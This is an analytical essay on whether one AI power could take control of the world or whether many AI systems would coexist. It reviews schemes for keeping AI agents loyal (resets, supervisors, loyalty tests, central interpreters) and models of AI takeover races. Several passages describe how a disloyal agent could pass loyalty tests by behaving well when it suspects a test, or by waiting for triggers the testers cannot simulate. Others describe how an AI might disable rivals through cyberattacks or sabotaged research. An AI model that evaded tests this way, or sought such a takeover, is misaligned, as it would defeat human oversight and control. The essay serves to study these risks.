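With five copies, at least three have to fail together, and the chance of that is about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of roughly 30.

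In a long computation, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The remedy is to split the computation into short parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common output, a method the mathematician John von Neumann studied in the 1950s. A computation with *w* steps has *w* chances to go wrong, so the error rate per step has to shrink in proportion to 1/*w* to keep the overall risk the same. Errors fall exponentially as copies are added, so the number of copies only has to grow in proportion to log *w*, and the total work in proportion to *w* log *w*. Going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the number of copies each step needs.

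All this assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each copy's errors come from a flaw that every copy shares.

| Copies voting | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% |

After the third copy, voting hardly helps, because no number of copies can outvote the shared flaw.

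It is fair to assume that stray bit flips happen independently in each copy. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this assumption fails for large accidents such as a meteor strike, so they would spread the copies out. But distance doesn't protect against a flaw in the model itself, because every copy has it. Even models from rival companies often pick the same wrong answer. If the founders stored their goal incorrectly, error correction would preserve the mistake.

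### Resets, supervisors and loyalty tests

Error correction makes a program run as written, but as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, it does not stop a correctly running program from learning something that changes its goals. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file that nothing else it learned could alter, protecting the file would be enough. But human values seem to consist of many intuitions and habits of thought spread throughout the mind, and an AI's values might too. Most of Finnveden and colleagues' proposals are for this harder case.

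The simplest way is to reset agents often. A port agent could start each morning from the same thoroughly tested state, with a briefing on ships and stocks, so it would have a day to drift instead of years. The weak point is the briefing, because if the previous day's agent wrote it, it might bring back some of that agent's habits. When researchers moved memories from one agent to others in the social-network experiment, the memories alone changed how the recipients behaved.

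Some jobs need years of accumulated knowledge, which frequent resets would erase. For these jobs, the institution would set up a hierarchy in which systems that have changed less check more experienced ones. The supervisor of an experienced port agent would know less about the port and could not judge every decision, but it would only need to recognise and block catastrophic ones, such as an order to cut the port's link to the centre.

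The institution could also control how agents acquire new skills. It would experiment to find the smallest change to a trusted AI that provides a skill, and test the changed AI before putting it to work. Agents in the field would then get skills developed elsewhere under supervision. This would suit skills that can wait, but it would not help a port agent facing an attack nobody had seen before.

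Agents would also face repeated loyalty tests. Testers might simulate a crisis in which an agent could betray the institution, or show the agent suspicious conduct that it ought to report. A disloyal agent might behave well only because it suspected a test. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as capable as the agent would notice any clue that gave the test away, and could design tests that left the agent unsure whether it was being tested.

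Even so, testers cannot produce every situation. An agent could wait to rebel until it saw the prime factors of an enormous number, which it could easily check but the testers could not find. It could also wait for a pattern of events lasting years, which would be hard to simulate. The institution might respond by supervising agents closely when they met such inputs, or by searching their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Nobody knows how readable the computations of future AIs will be, but Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to sacrifice a lot for transparency could make them highly transparent.

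Treating human minds this way would be seriously wrong, and the same might be true for AIs. Finnveden and colleagues leave the question about AIs open, but point out that unscrupulous rulers might use these methods even if doing so is wrong.

### One interpreter for everyone

Supervisors need a standard to check against. Each supervisor could hold other agents to its own understanding of the goal. Alternatively, a central group of minds could interpret the goal for everyone, and supervisors would check only that each agent was trying to do what that group wanted.

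Finnveden and colleagues expect an institution with a complex goal to prefer to interpret it centrally. The centre could think hard about each ruling, and an agent that wanted to follow the goal would ask when unsure. If every port applied its own version of the goal, small differences might grow into conflicts. A single central interpreter could mislead the whole world at once, so they suggest having several, which would settle their disagreements before anyone acted on the answer.

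Whether an agent can consult the centre depends on its distance and how quickly it must act. On Earth, an agent would have plenty of time to ask about rationing a city, but during a fast software attack it would have to predict the centre's answer. Between stars, asking would take years. Finnveden and colleagues would give each expedition its own stable copy of the original values. Separated colonies might develop different methods, but they would keep the same goals and carry identical procedures for settling their differences if they ever met.

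### When new knowledge changes the goal

A goal refers to things in the world, so learning about the world can change what the goal means. Suppose most of a city's inhabitants became emulated minds that needed electricity instead of grain. An agent might conclude that "keep every city fed" now covered the power supply. That could be drift, or a better understanding of the goal than its founders had. Finnveden and colleagues concede that it is unclear what might happen to an AI's goals if the concepts behind them shifted.

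They suggest three signs of drift. An agent's new view might plainly contradict the values the founders stated. A less-informed copy, given an accurate summary of the new view, might be sure that the view broke a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the agent's conclusion might depend on the order in which it heard the arguments, which the institution could check by briefing many fresh copies in different ways and comparing their answers.

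If the copies could not agree, a cautious institution could pick a tolerable option and then keep the troublesome argument away from its agents. It could ban some kinds of philosophy, or even halt technological progress to prevent unfamiliar cases. Halting progress would avoid the trouble Tivy sees in American liberty, because an institution that stopped changing the world would have little reason to revise its concepts.

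Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about this stagnant kind of rule, which they think could last for millions of years on Earth. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years if it met no aliens. But they admit they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

Formation Research, a group concerned about lock-in, agrees that error correction would make digital rulers very stable, and regards this as a danger. To prevent it, the group proposes measures such as adding random noise to a ruling AI's parameters and building in regular restarts. Restarts can have opposite effects on local agents and on a central ruler. A port agent can lose its memory safely because the rest of the institution carries on and briefs it. A ruling AI that lost its memory would have to re-establish control, and others might escape its control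 in the meantime. The group notes that built-in restarts would fail if the AI could redesign itself.

### Emulated minds that act as one organism

Shulman (2010) made a similar argument about brain emulations twelve years earlier, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He used *superorganism* for a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its aims. The group could save an emulation when it was rested, alert and demonstrably loyal. It would run a copy of that saved state for an hour-long task, then delete the copy and use a fresh one for the next task. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times over, because every task would go to a mind at its best. No copy would live long enough for its values to change, and billions of them could staff an army, a police force and a civil service.

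He also argued that competition would favour superorganisms. If emulations multiplied until wages barely paid for their hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. They could also take risks in war that individuals would not. Self-concerned individuals would dread a first strike that would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of their own side, while a superorganism could make new copies and carry on.

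Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) disputes much of this. He notes that loyalty and shared values are strong in small groups but weak in large ones, both in nature and in human organisations. Sharing values doesn't ensure that agents coordinate well, and property, contracts and trade can let agents coordinate even when their values differ. Emulations could even agree, before their creation, to contracts under which their lives would end when they could no longer pay to go on living.

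Hanson also thinks that relying on short-lived copies of one mind would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapted to different jobs might be impossible to merge, and the mind that was best on average might be worse at each job than that job's specialist. He accepts that copies with the same training will find it easier to coordinate, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

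The evidence from nature and history is weaker than it looks, because it comes from groups whose members nobody could copy or reset, and Shulman's proposal depends on doing both. The objection about merging is also somewhat weaker now, because distributed training already combines what separate copies of a model have learned. But those copies are synchronized often and learn related things, so combining them is very different from merging minds that have spent years in different jobs.

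### Companies made of copies

Companies tend to stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that AGI could remove most of this limit. If every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, a company would avoid nearly all the losses it now suffers from conflicting interests, such as the cost of monitoring staff and the harm done by office politics. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything. Some countries might foresee this and put their entire economies under a single AGI to outcompete the rest.

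The savings come from removing differences in values. Agents would still have different information, so two perfectly loyal port agents could promise the same grain to two cities.

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) suggests how a company might reduce that problem too. He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. A central version with enormous computing power constantly sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn. Patel sees no principal-agent problem among them, but he expects a worse one between the AI managers and the human shareholders, because the managers would know almost everything about the company and the shareholders almost nothing. He was "25% sure" that the overall picture was roughly right.

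Tivy also gives a reason why one company might not absorb the whole economy. Internal planning can be more efficient than a market in the short run, but it needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide. Without one, a huge company could become very good at carrying out plans that no longer suited the world. A singleton would have no outside market to correct it. It could make its own divisions compete, but each would then have a stake in its own survival, which is how he expects factions to begin.

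### Guards over distant colonies

A central AI might use rewards and threats to control distant agents that aren't loyal to it. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines one governing distant solar systems this way. The rewards would mostly be information, such as answers to problems that a colony could not solve alone. The threats would have to be enforced locally, because the central AI's forces would take too long to arrive. Rome had a similar problem and relied on troops and officials in the provinces who could punish people at once.

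Tegmark suggests that the guards could be AIs simple enough to be completely loyal. In his example, the ruler places a white dwarf, the dense remains of a burnt-out star, close to a colony. A white dwarf explodes if its mass exceeds about 1.4 times that of the Sun, and this one is just below the limit. The guard sets off the explosion if the colony does not deliver its monthly quota of, say, mathematical proofs.

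The centre would remain supreme for as long as its threat worked, even if the colony wanted something entirely different, and that supremacy is all Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires. Tegmark's example therefore challenges the last step of the argument from local agents, even if every earlier step is correct.

But a simple guard can enforce only the rules it has, and a far more intelligent colony would look for ways to deceive or disable it. The guard might also destroy an obedient colony whose payment was late for an innocent reason. The research organisation Forethought, in *A nightwatchman on every probe*, also concludes that enforcement on this scale must be local, since nearby galaxies might take millions of years to learn of an attack and prepare a response. It proposes superintelligent surveillance aboard every probe. Such a guard would be harder to fool than Tegmark's, but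 the ruler would again have to worry about what it wanted.

### Would copies be allies?

Identical agents do not necessarily support one another, because a goal may refer to whoever holds it, as in "keep *me* running" or "fill *my* warehouses". Philosophers call such goals *indexical*. Two port agents with the same instruction to fill their own warehouses would compete for grain, and error correction would preserve their rivalry by keeping that instruction unchanged.

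Finnveden and colleagues recognise this problem for emulations. People care especially about their own happiness, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own. Finnveden and colleagues expect designers to have more control over the goals of a newly designed AI, and a designer could try to give it goals that don't refer to itself. But training might still teach each port agent to favour its own port if it rewarded the agent for results there.

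Shulman gives a reason to expect copies of an emulation to cooperate. An emulation that is about to split into two and cares equally about both successors will want them to care about each other, and it can prepare itself accordingly. Superorganisms also need members who do not mind deletion. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person would survive, and slightly fewer that the person would die. An employer choosing whom to emulate could pick people who believe the person would survive.

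Many AIs will differ from one another because companies adjust a model for different uses after its initial training, and rival companies train separate models. This is a good reason to doubt that all the AIs in a mixed economy would unite against humans. It matters less for a singleton that builds all its own agents and can decide how much they differ.

### What loyalty costs

Sceptics argue that even if these methods worked, keeping its agents loyal would make a singleton less able to adapt. Resets and supervision limit learning without preventing it entirely, so the loss would depend on how strict they were. In tests by Das and colleagues, personal assistants that could not learn behaved unsafely less often than those that could, but they completed fewer tasks.

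A singleton with no rivals could tolerate a lot of inefficiency. Finnveden and colleagues point out that its AIs would not have to be the best anyone could build, because the singleton could forbid better ones. Human-level agents would be enough, and the singleton could check them with slow, wasteful methods.

A dominant institution might even assign an AI to watch each human. By one rough estimate, computing power similar to or greater than that of a human brain could be rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so the cost could become small. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone so closely. They are less sure of this for cybersecurity, since a single attack might do worldwide damage in a highly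 centralised world.

Slower growth that a lone ruler could ignore might ruin a power with rivals. Suppose two powers start out equal. One grows by 10% a year, and the other by 9% because it resets its agents and tests every new skill before using it. After a century the less careful power is 2.5 times as large, and after 500 years it is almost 100 times as large. Shulman warned of this kind of pressure among emulations, where competition could force everyone to adopt a software change that made emulations more productive but risked altering their values.

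But unity also saves money, so keeping agents loyal will not always be a competitive disadvantage. Dai's single-AGI economy would avoid the losses its rivals suffered from internal conflict. If the savings exceeded the cost of resets and supervision, the most unified power would tend to win, and it would then have no rivals. Otherwise the winner would probably be a power that had let its agents learn freely, and it would start its rule unsure of their loyalty.

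A new ruler would not have to make its agents perfectly loyal at once. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could start with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. But the ruler would first have to reset or replace the agents that had just given it control of the world, and those agents might be strong enough to refuse.

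## How likely is it that no single AI power takes control?

If several AI developers or countries stay close enough in capability, none of them will be able to take control, and the world will be multipolar even if every agent obeys its owner perfectly. Critics of singletons could therefore be wrong that local agents would diverge from a central policy and still be right that no single AI will rule.

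Bostrom calls the lead needed to take control a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains it as roughly the point at which one faction can take over the world. Having this advantage depends on rivals' abilities as much as on the leader's. An AI far beyond human ability wouldn't have it over five equally able rivals, while a much weaker AI might have it if nobody else had anything similar. Whether anyone gets that far ahead depends on how fast AI improves and how widely the improvements spread.

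### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and by "local" he meant that one AI would leave everything else behind. He said that most of his critics objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the idea of local growth.

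Yudkowsky based his case on what happens when an AI works on its own design. An AI asked for a better chess program produces only that program, but if it finds a better way to store memories and rewrites itself to use it, a better AI tackles the next problem. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He also saw no sign that improvement gets harder on the way to human intelligence. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and they evolved through natural selection, which involves no understanding of design.

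Hanson replied that seeing a flaw is different from knowing how to fix it. People can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. His main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before most people, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought minds were like cities, which work well because people have got a great many details right. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than the rest.

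They also disagreed about how much AIs would share. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with different designs would store what they learned in such different forms that they could hardly trade knowledge, so each would have to grow alone. Hanson expected designs to converge on common standards, as they do in most technologies, and groups that shared improvements to then beat any that started from scratch alone.

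Hanson's account fits the early development of AI better than Yudkowsky's. Today's models learn from a great deal of human writing, and several companies have reached similar abilities by similar methods. But the growth Yudkowsky described would begin only once an AI could do most of the research on itself, so a close race before that point does not refute him. He also allowed that the growth could take two years without damaging his main argument. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

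### Gradual growth can be fast

Ten years later the AI researcher Paul Christiano took Hanson's side, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. In 2018 he argued for gradual growth, usually called *slow takeoff*, on the grounds that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. By the time anyone built an AI that could have conquered the world of 2018, weaker AIs would already have transformed that world and armed its other inhabitants. Most technologies have developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

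The best counterexample to gradual growth was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A fairly small change in the brain took our ancestors from using sticks to building cities, so an AI slightly below the crucial level might be of little use to an employer. Defenders of gradual growth replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, while companies would try hard to make every early AI useful.

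The "slow" takeoff this side expected would still be fast. They expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it doubled within any one-year period. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a "soft" takeoff as an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster, which would take one to ten years if the original took a century. The essay it reviews argued that even this growth could give one party a decisive advantage, but its author later found an important flaw in the argument. Economic growth may also be a poor warning sign, because an AI could put its owner in a position to seize power before it had much effect on output.

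The speed of AI growth matters to a takeover mainly in comparison with the gap between rival developers. If AI took three years to go from doing a fifth of all paid work to doing all of it, the upheaval would be faster than any in history. But no single month would bring an unusually large change, and a developer three months behind the leader might remain competitive throughout.

### What a three-month lead is worth

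If capability doubles every *T* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*T*) times that of its nearest rival.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 8 times | about 8,000 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 64 times | 67 million times |

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) from the evaluation group METR measured *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model succeeds at half the time. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the leading AI could manage 18-hour tasks, a rival three months behind could manage 10-hour tasks. For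 a three-month lead to make the leader 100 times as capable as its rival, capability would have to double about every two weeks.

While the doubling time stays constant, the ratio between the two sides doesn't change, however fast they grow. A small lead becomes a huge one only if the doublings start to come faster.

### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

Suppose the leader's first doubling takes 3.6 months and a rival follows the same path three months behind. This table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's, depending on whether each doubling is slower or faster than the last.

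| Months since the leader started | Each doubling takes 25% longer | Each takes the same time | Each takes 20% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 17 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 74 |

If improvement gets harder, the rival catches up in relative terms. If it gets easier, the lead hardly matters for the first year and then becomes overwhelming within a few months. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, capability would become infinite after 18 months, so something would have to slow its growth before then. Knowing that a race is close at the start is therefore little help in predicting how it will end, unless one also knows the returns to self-improvement.

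There is some evidence that AI progress has sped up. In October 2026 METR studied how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

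In November METR also analysed figures that OpenAI had published on how well its base models predict unseen text. The models' prediction errors had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. These figures come from one company, and a given drop in prediction error does not always bring the same gain in useful ability.

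In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he expected, but that a runaway acceleration afterwards is only moderately more likely than he had thought. He divides the feedback loop that could drive this acceleration into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind less about the second, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and a chip shortage could still become a serious constraint later. He changed his mind a little about the third, because some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from AI progress getting easier.

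The length of each cycle also matters. If training a new model takes three to six months, a developer with a three-month lead completes at most one extra cycle before its rival catches up to where it was. Today's models think far more slowly than a computer's clock runs, because each token takes a vast number of operations. Early writers on self-improvement sometimes imagined cycles of seconds or hours because they assumed an AI would think at clock speed. An AI might shorten the cycle by learning on the job, or by rewriting the software around its model without retraining the model itself. Speeding up the construction of chip factories and power stations, which takes years, would be harder.

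### Turning a lead into control

A leading AI would need time to turn its capability into power. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, points out that scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 but nobody exploded an atomic bomb until July 1945. The United States was the only country with the bomb for the next four years and still did not rule the world. Wu adds that a rival needs only enough strength to resist, and can usually acquire that before the leader acquires enough to dominate.

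In a race measured in months, many routes to power would be too slow. An AI could earn a fortune and buy up the world's chips, or win political influence and have its rivals banned, but elections can be years apart and factories take years to build. Breaking into a rival's computers could be much quicker. An intruder could delete the rival's models, or plant small errors that spoiled its research for months before anyone understood why. A biological attack on the people who run rival projects might take weeks or months to prepare. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether attacking takes fewer resources than defending against the attack.

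The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, built a model around this contest. It assumes that the first powerful AI will try to disable the second, and that the second will try to protect itself. The model has three important quantities:

- attack time, which the first AI needs to plan and carry out its attack
- defence time, which the second AI needs to protect itself
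- lag, which is how much later the second AI starts.

Both AIs also need some time to become capable of attacking or defending at all, but the model assumes it is the same for each, so it cancels out. The first AI wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If the defender starts 60 days after the first AI and needs 20 days to prepare its defence, it is ready on day 80. An attack that takes 70 days therefore succeeds, while one that takes 90 days comes too late. Because the defender starts later, it has to work faster than the attacker just to break even. The first AI is certain to win unless the attack time is longer than the lag and also longer than the defence time.

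Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine, for example, someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days, and a defence time about half as long as the attack. Given the probabilities they assign to this person, the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. But if the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with modest uncertainty about each, the chance is about 0.3%. The model therefore supports neither outcome on its own.

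Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see a provisional case for expecting attacks to be quicker than defences, at least in cyberwarfare. If an attacker and a defender can each find only one weakness in a large system, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker will get in. But if both can search thoroughly, the defender may find and repair nearly every weakness. So more capable AI could help the attacker at first and the defender later. An AI that could search its own software for flaws before any rival was ready to attack would have a head start on defence.

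Bostrom argued that the shape of the growth curve matters too. In his example, one project starts six months ahead of another. The leader takes nine months to reach the point where its AI mostly drives its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. By then, its rival is still three months from the nine-month point. In the simple version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the curve's shape makes no difference, because a completed defence works against an attacker of any strength. They accept that the shape would matter if the result depended on relative strength. The result probably does depend on it, since a defence that could stop an equal might not stop an opponent 8,000 times as capable.

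An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should then attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If it valued a failed attack as highly as peace, any chance of winning would justify attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failure worse for the attacker, for instance by having AIs depend on one another for trade. They also suggest keeping each AI unsure whether it is ahead, because an AI that might be behind has more reason to put its effort into defence.

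More rivals make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to defeat all of them. If it had a 92% chance of defeating each one, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 66% chance of defeating five rivals and a 43% chance of defeating ten. The rivals could also join forces against a leader that would beat any one of them alone. But the outcomes might be far from independent, since one undiscovered flaw in widely used software could make every rival vulnerable at once.

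The model leaves out bargaining, on the grounds that a leader could not be trusted to keep a promise once it could gain by breaking it. The model also covers only one round of conflict, so a power that failed to win early might still conquer or absorb the others later.

Many precautions against a takeover work whatever the attacker's aims. Better security at AI companies would equally hinder an AI that wanted to harm people and a well-meaning one that wanted to disable a dangerous competitor.

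### How close the race is in late 2026

The leading American developers are very close in capability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-point lead represents roughly seven weeks of progress. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, that lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable. OpenAI's model led in mathematics, but Anthropic's led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

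Newer models have not given any developer a clear lead. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon not far behind. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, although it did badly at software engineering.

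Models that tie on benchmarks can still differ in how well they do real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and had the results graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Public rankings also leave out the stronger models that companies keep for their own use, which are the ones that would matter in a takeover.

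Openly downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, are further behind. Epoch AI estimates that they lag by four months on average, which would make the leaders a little over twice as capable at the current doubling time. The gap in hardware looks much larger. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This compares only two sites, but it suggests that Chinese developers have kept within months of the leaders with far fewer chips. They might find that harder once AIs do most of the research, because the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on how many chips it has.

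For this reason, a government may be more likely than a company to take control. If the United States combined its leading developers into one project, the near-tie between them would no longer matter, but the project's lead over China would.

Much also depends on whether developers sell their best AI or keep it to themselves. *Paths to singleton* argues that if they sell it, anyone with money can match the leader, which favours a multipolar world. If they keep it, the leader can at some point stop earning money and use all its AI to improve itself. The essay gives three reasons why even secretive projects might stay level with each other: they may rent out their AI, their methods may leak, and further intelligence may stop being worth its cost.

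Developers currently sell access to their models but withhold some information that could help rivals. Anyone can rent GPT-6.2 Astra for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and a rival could use such a model to help design its own. But Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report to withhold information that could speed up other developers. As AI does more of the research, the most valuable secrets may be about how to improve AI, and a company can keep those while still selling access to the resulting models.

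Nobody has a well-founded probability for the outcome. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but that is a judgement about the very long run. *The Polarity Problem* gives 92%, based on numbers chosen for illustration. On present figures, one company is unlikely to be able to take control in the near future by being ahead. A lead of weeks or a few months amounts to about a factor of two in capability, which is rarely enough to subdue several alert rivals at once. The same lead would be a much larger advantage if doubling times fell from months to weeks. The recent acceleration is a reason to take that possibility seriously, and a developer that reached this stage first might have good reason to hide it.

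## What would a gradually growing world of many AIs look like?

If no company, government or AI gets far enough ahead to take control, AI will spread through a world that still has many centres of power. Several writers have worked out what such a world might be like, but they disagree about how fast it would change and what place AIs would have in it. Some expect AIs to be workers and owners with their own incomes, while others expect them to own nothing and remain products that people and companies use.

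### A few rivals or countless agents

A multipolar world might contain a handful of AIs, each as strong as a great power, or billions of agents that hardly matter individually. With only a handful, each AI has to consider how the others would respond to its moves. *Game theory*, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is then the natural way to analyze what they do. For example, if three AIs control 40%, 35% and 25% of the world's shipping, the smaller two can outweigh the largest by uniting, so all three have reason to put a lot of effort into alliances.

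If there were a billion AI shipping agents, an alliance between two of them would change nothing. Each agent would have to accept the going price, and those that ran at a loss would disappear. Economics and evolutionary theory would explain this world better than studying any one agent's plans, because the outcome would depend on which kinds of agent made money and got copied.

The number of rivals also affects how much they earn. In a textbook model of competition, suppose that the price of a service is 100 minus the number of units on sale, and that each unit costs 10 to supply. If *n* equal sellers each choose the most profitable quantity given what the others supply, the price settles at

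(100 + 10*n*)/(*n* + 1).

In the model, one seller charges 55, three sellers charge 32.50, and a thousand charge about 10.09. A few rival AIs could therefore make large profits and spend them on whatever they valued, while very many AIs would earn little more than their running costs. The gap might be wider in practice, since the model assumes sellers don't collude, and three can collude more easily than a thousand.

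### Copied minds that earn little more than their keep

The most detailed account of a world with countless agents is still Hanson's society of brain emulations, or ems. An employer can train one em for a job and copy it a million times. As long as an em earns more than its hardware costs, somebody can profit by making another, so wages keep falling. Hanson expects nearly all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. He thinks 1,000 scanned humans competing for jobs, and a similar number of useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough for this to happen. Enslaving ems would add little profit, because free ems would already work for close to what they cost to run.

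These ems would be poor but would not suffer hunger or sickness, and they might work 12 hours of each day as they experience it. All the copies of one person form a *clan*, and most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Ems would trust their clans more than people trust their families, and clans would handle much of their members' finances, legal liability and pay negotiations. Shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities. Hanson also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems than among humans, because a ruler could think faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies.

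He expects the em economy to double every few weeks. That growth would seem gradual to a typical em but not to a human. A typical em, running 1,000 times faster than a human, would experience three weeks as about 57 years, so an economy that doubled in that time would seem to it to grow by only 1.2% a year. A human would see the same economy grow more than 100,000-fold in a year.

Humans could not compete for jobs and would all have to retire. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson predicts they would still be rich collectively and get richer fast, because they would own capital in a booming economy. Suppose humans start with half of all wealth, total wealth doubles every month, and human wealth doubles only every two months because humans spend part of their returns. After a year, humans are 64 times as rich, but their share of total wealth has fallen from 50% to about 0.8%.

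A person who started with no capital would still have none, so Hanson advises people to secure assets or insurance beforehand. Humans would also depend on ems to respect their property. Hanson compares humans in that world to today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob, though he admits that outcomes for humans are harder to predict because they would be marginal to the em world. The em era might last only a year or two, and he does not claim to know what would follow.

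Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and brains too complex for anyone to redesign much. He also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That now looks wrong, since language models already do a good deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. His argument about wages still partly holds, because any software is easy to copy. But he expects ems to take nearly every job because they are so similar to humans. He thinks it more plausible that if machines were very different from humans, each would do many jobs better than the other. Much of the rest of his account, including em romance, religion and city life, depends on ems having human minds.

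### AIs that own property under human laws

A simpler scenario has markets but no emulations. AIs with many different goals, including some that people would dislike, trade and compromise under laws that evolved from today's. They earn incomes and own property, which would require some kind of legal rights, and they may come to hold most of the wealth and power. Humans live on their own investments, which the law still protects.

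Defenders of this picture point out that although wealth among people, revenue among companies and strength among nations are very unequal, one party rarely holds more than 80% of the total. This is weak evidence about AI, because no person, company or nation has been able to copy itself within minutes.

A better argument is that war wastes resources and can go wrong, so a rational AI would usually gain more by trading. Suppose that AIs own 95% of the world's wealth and humans own 5%. If seizing the human share would destroy 10% of everything, the AIs would end up with at most 90% of the original total, less than the 95% they started with. Even when victory is certain, the AIs gain from attacking only if the war destroys a smaller fraction of the world's wealth than humans own.

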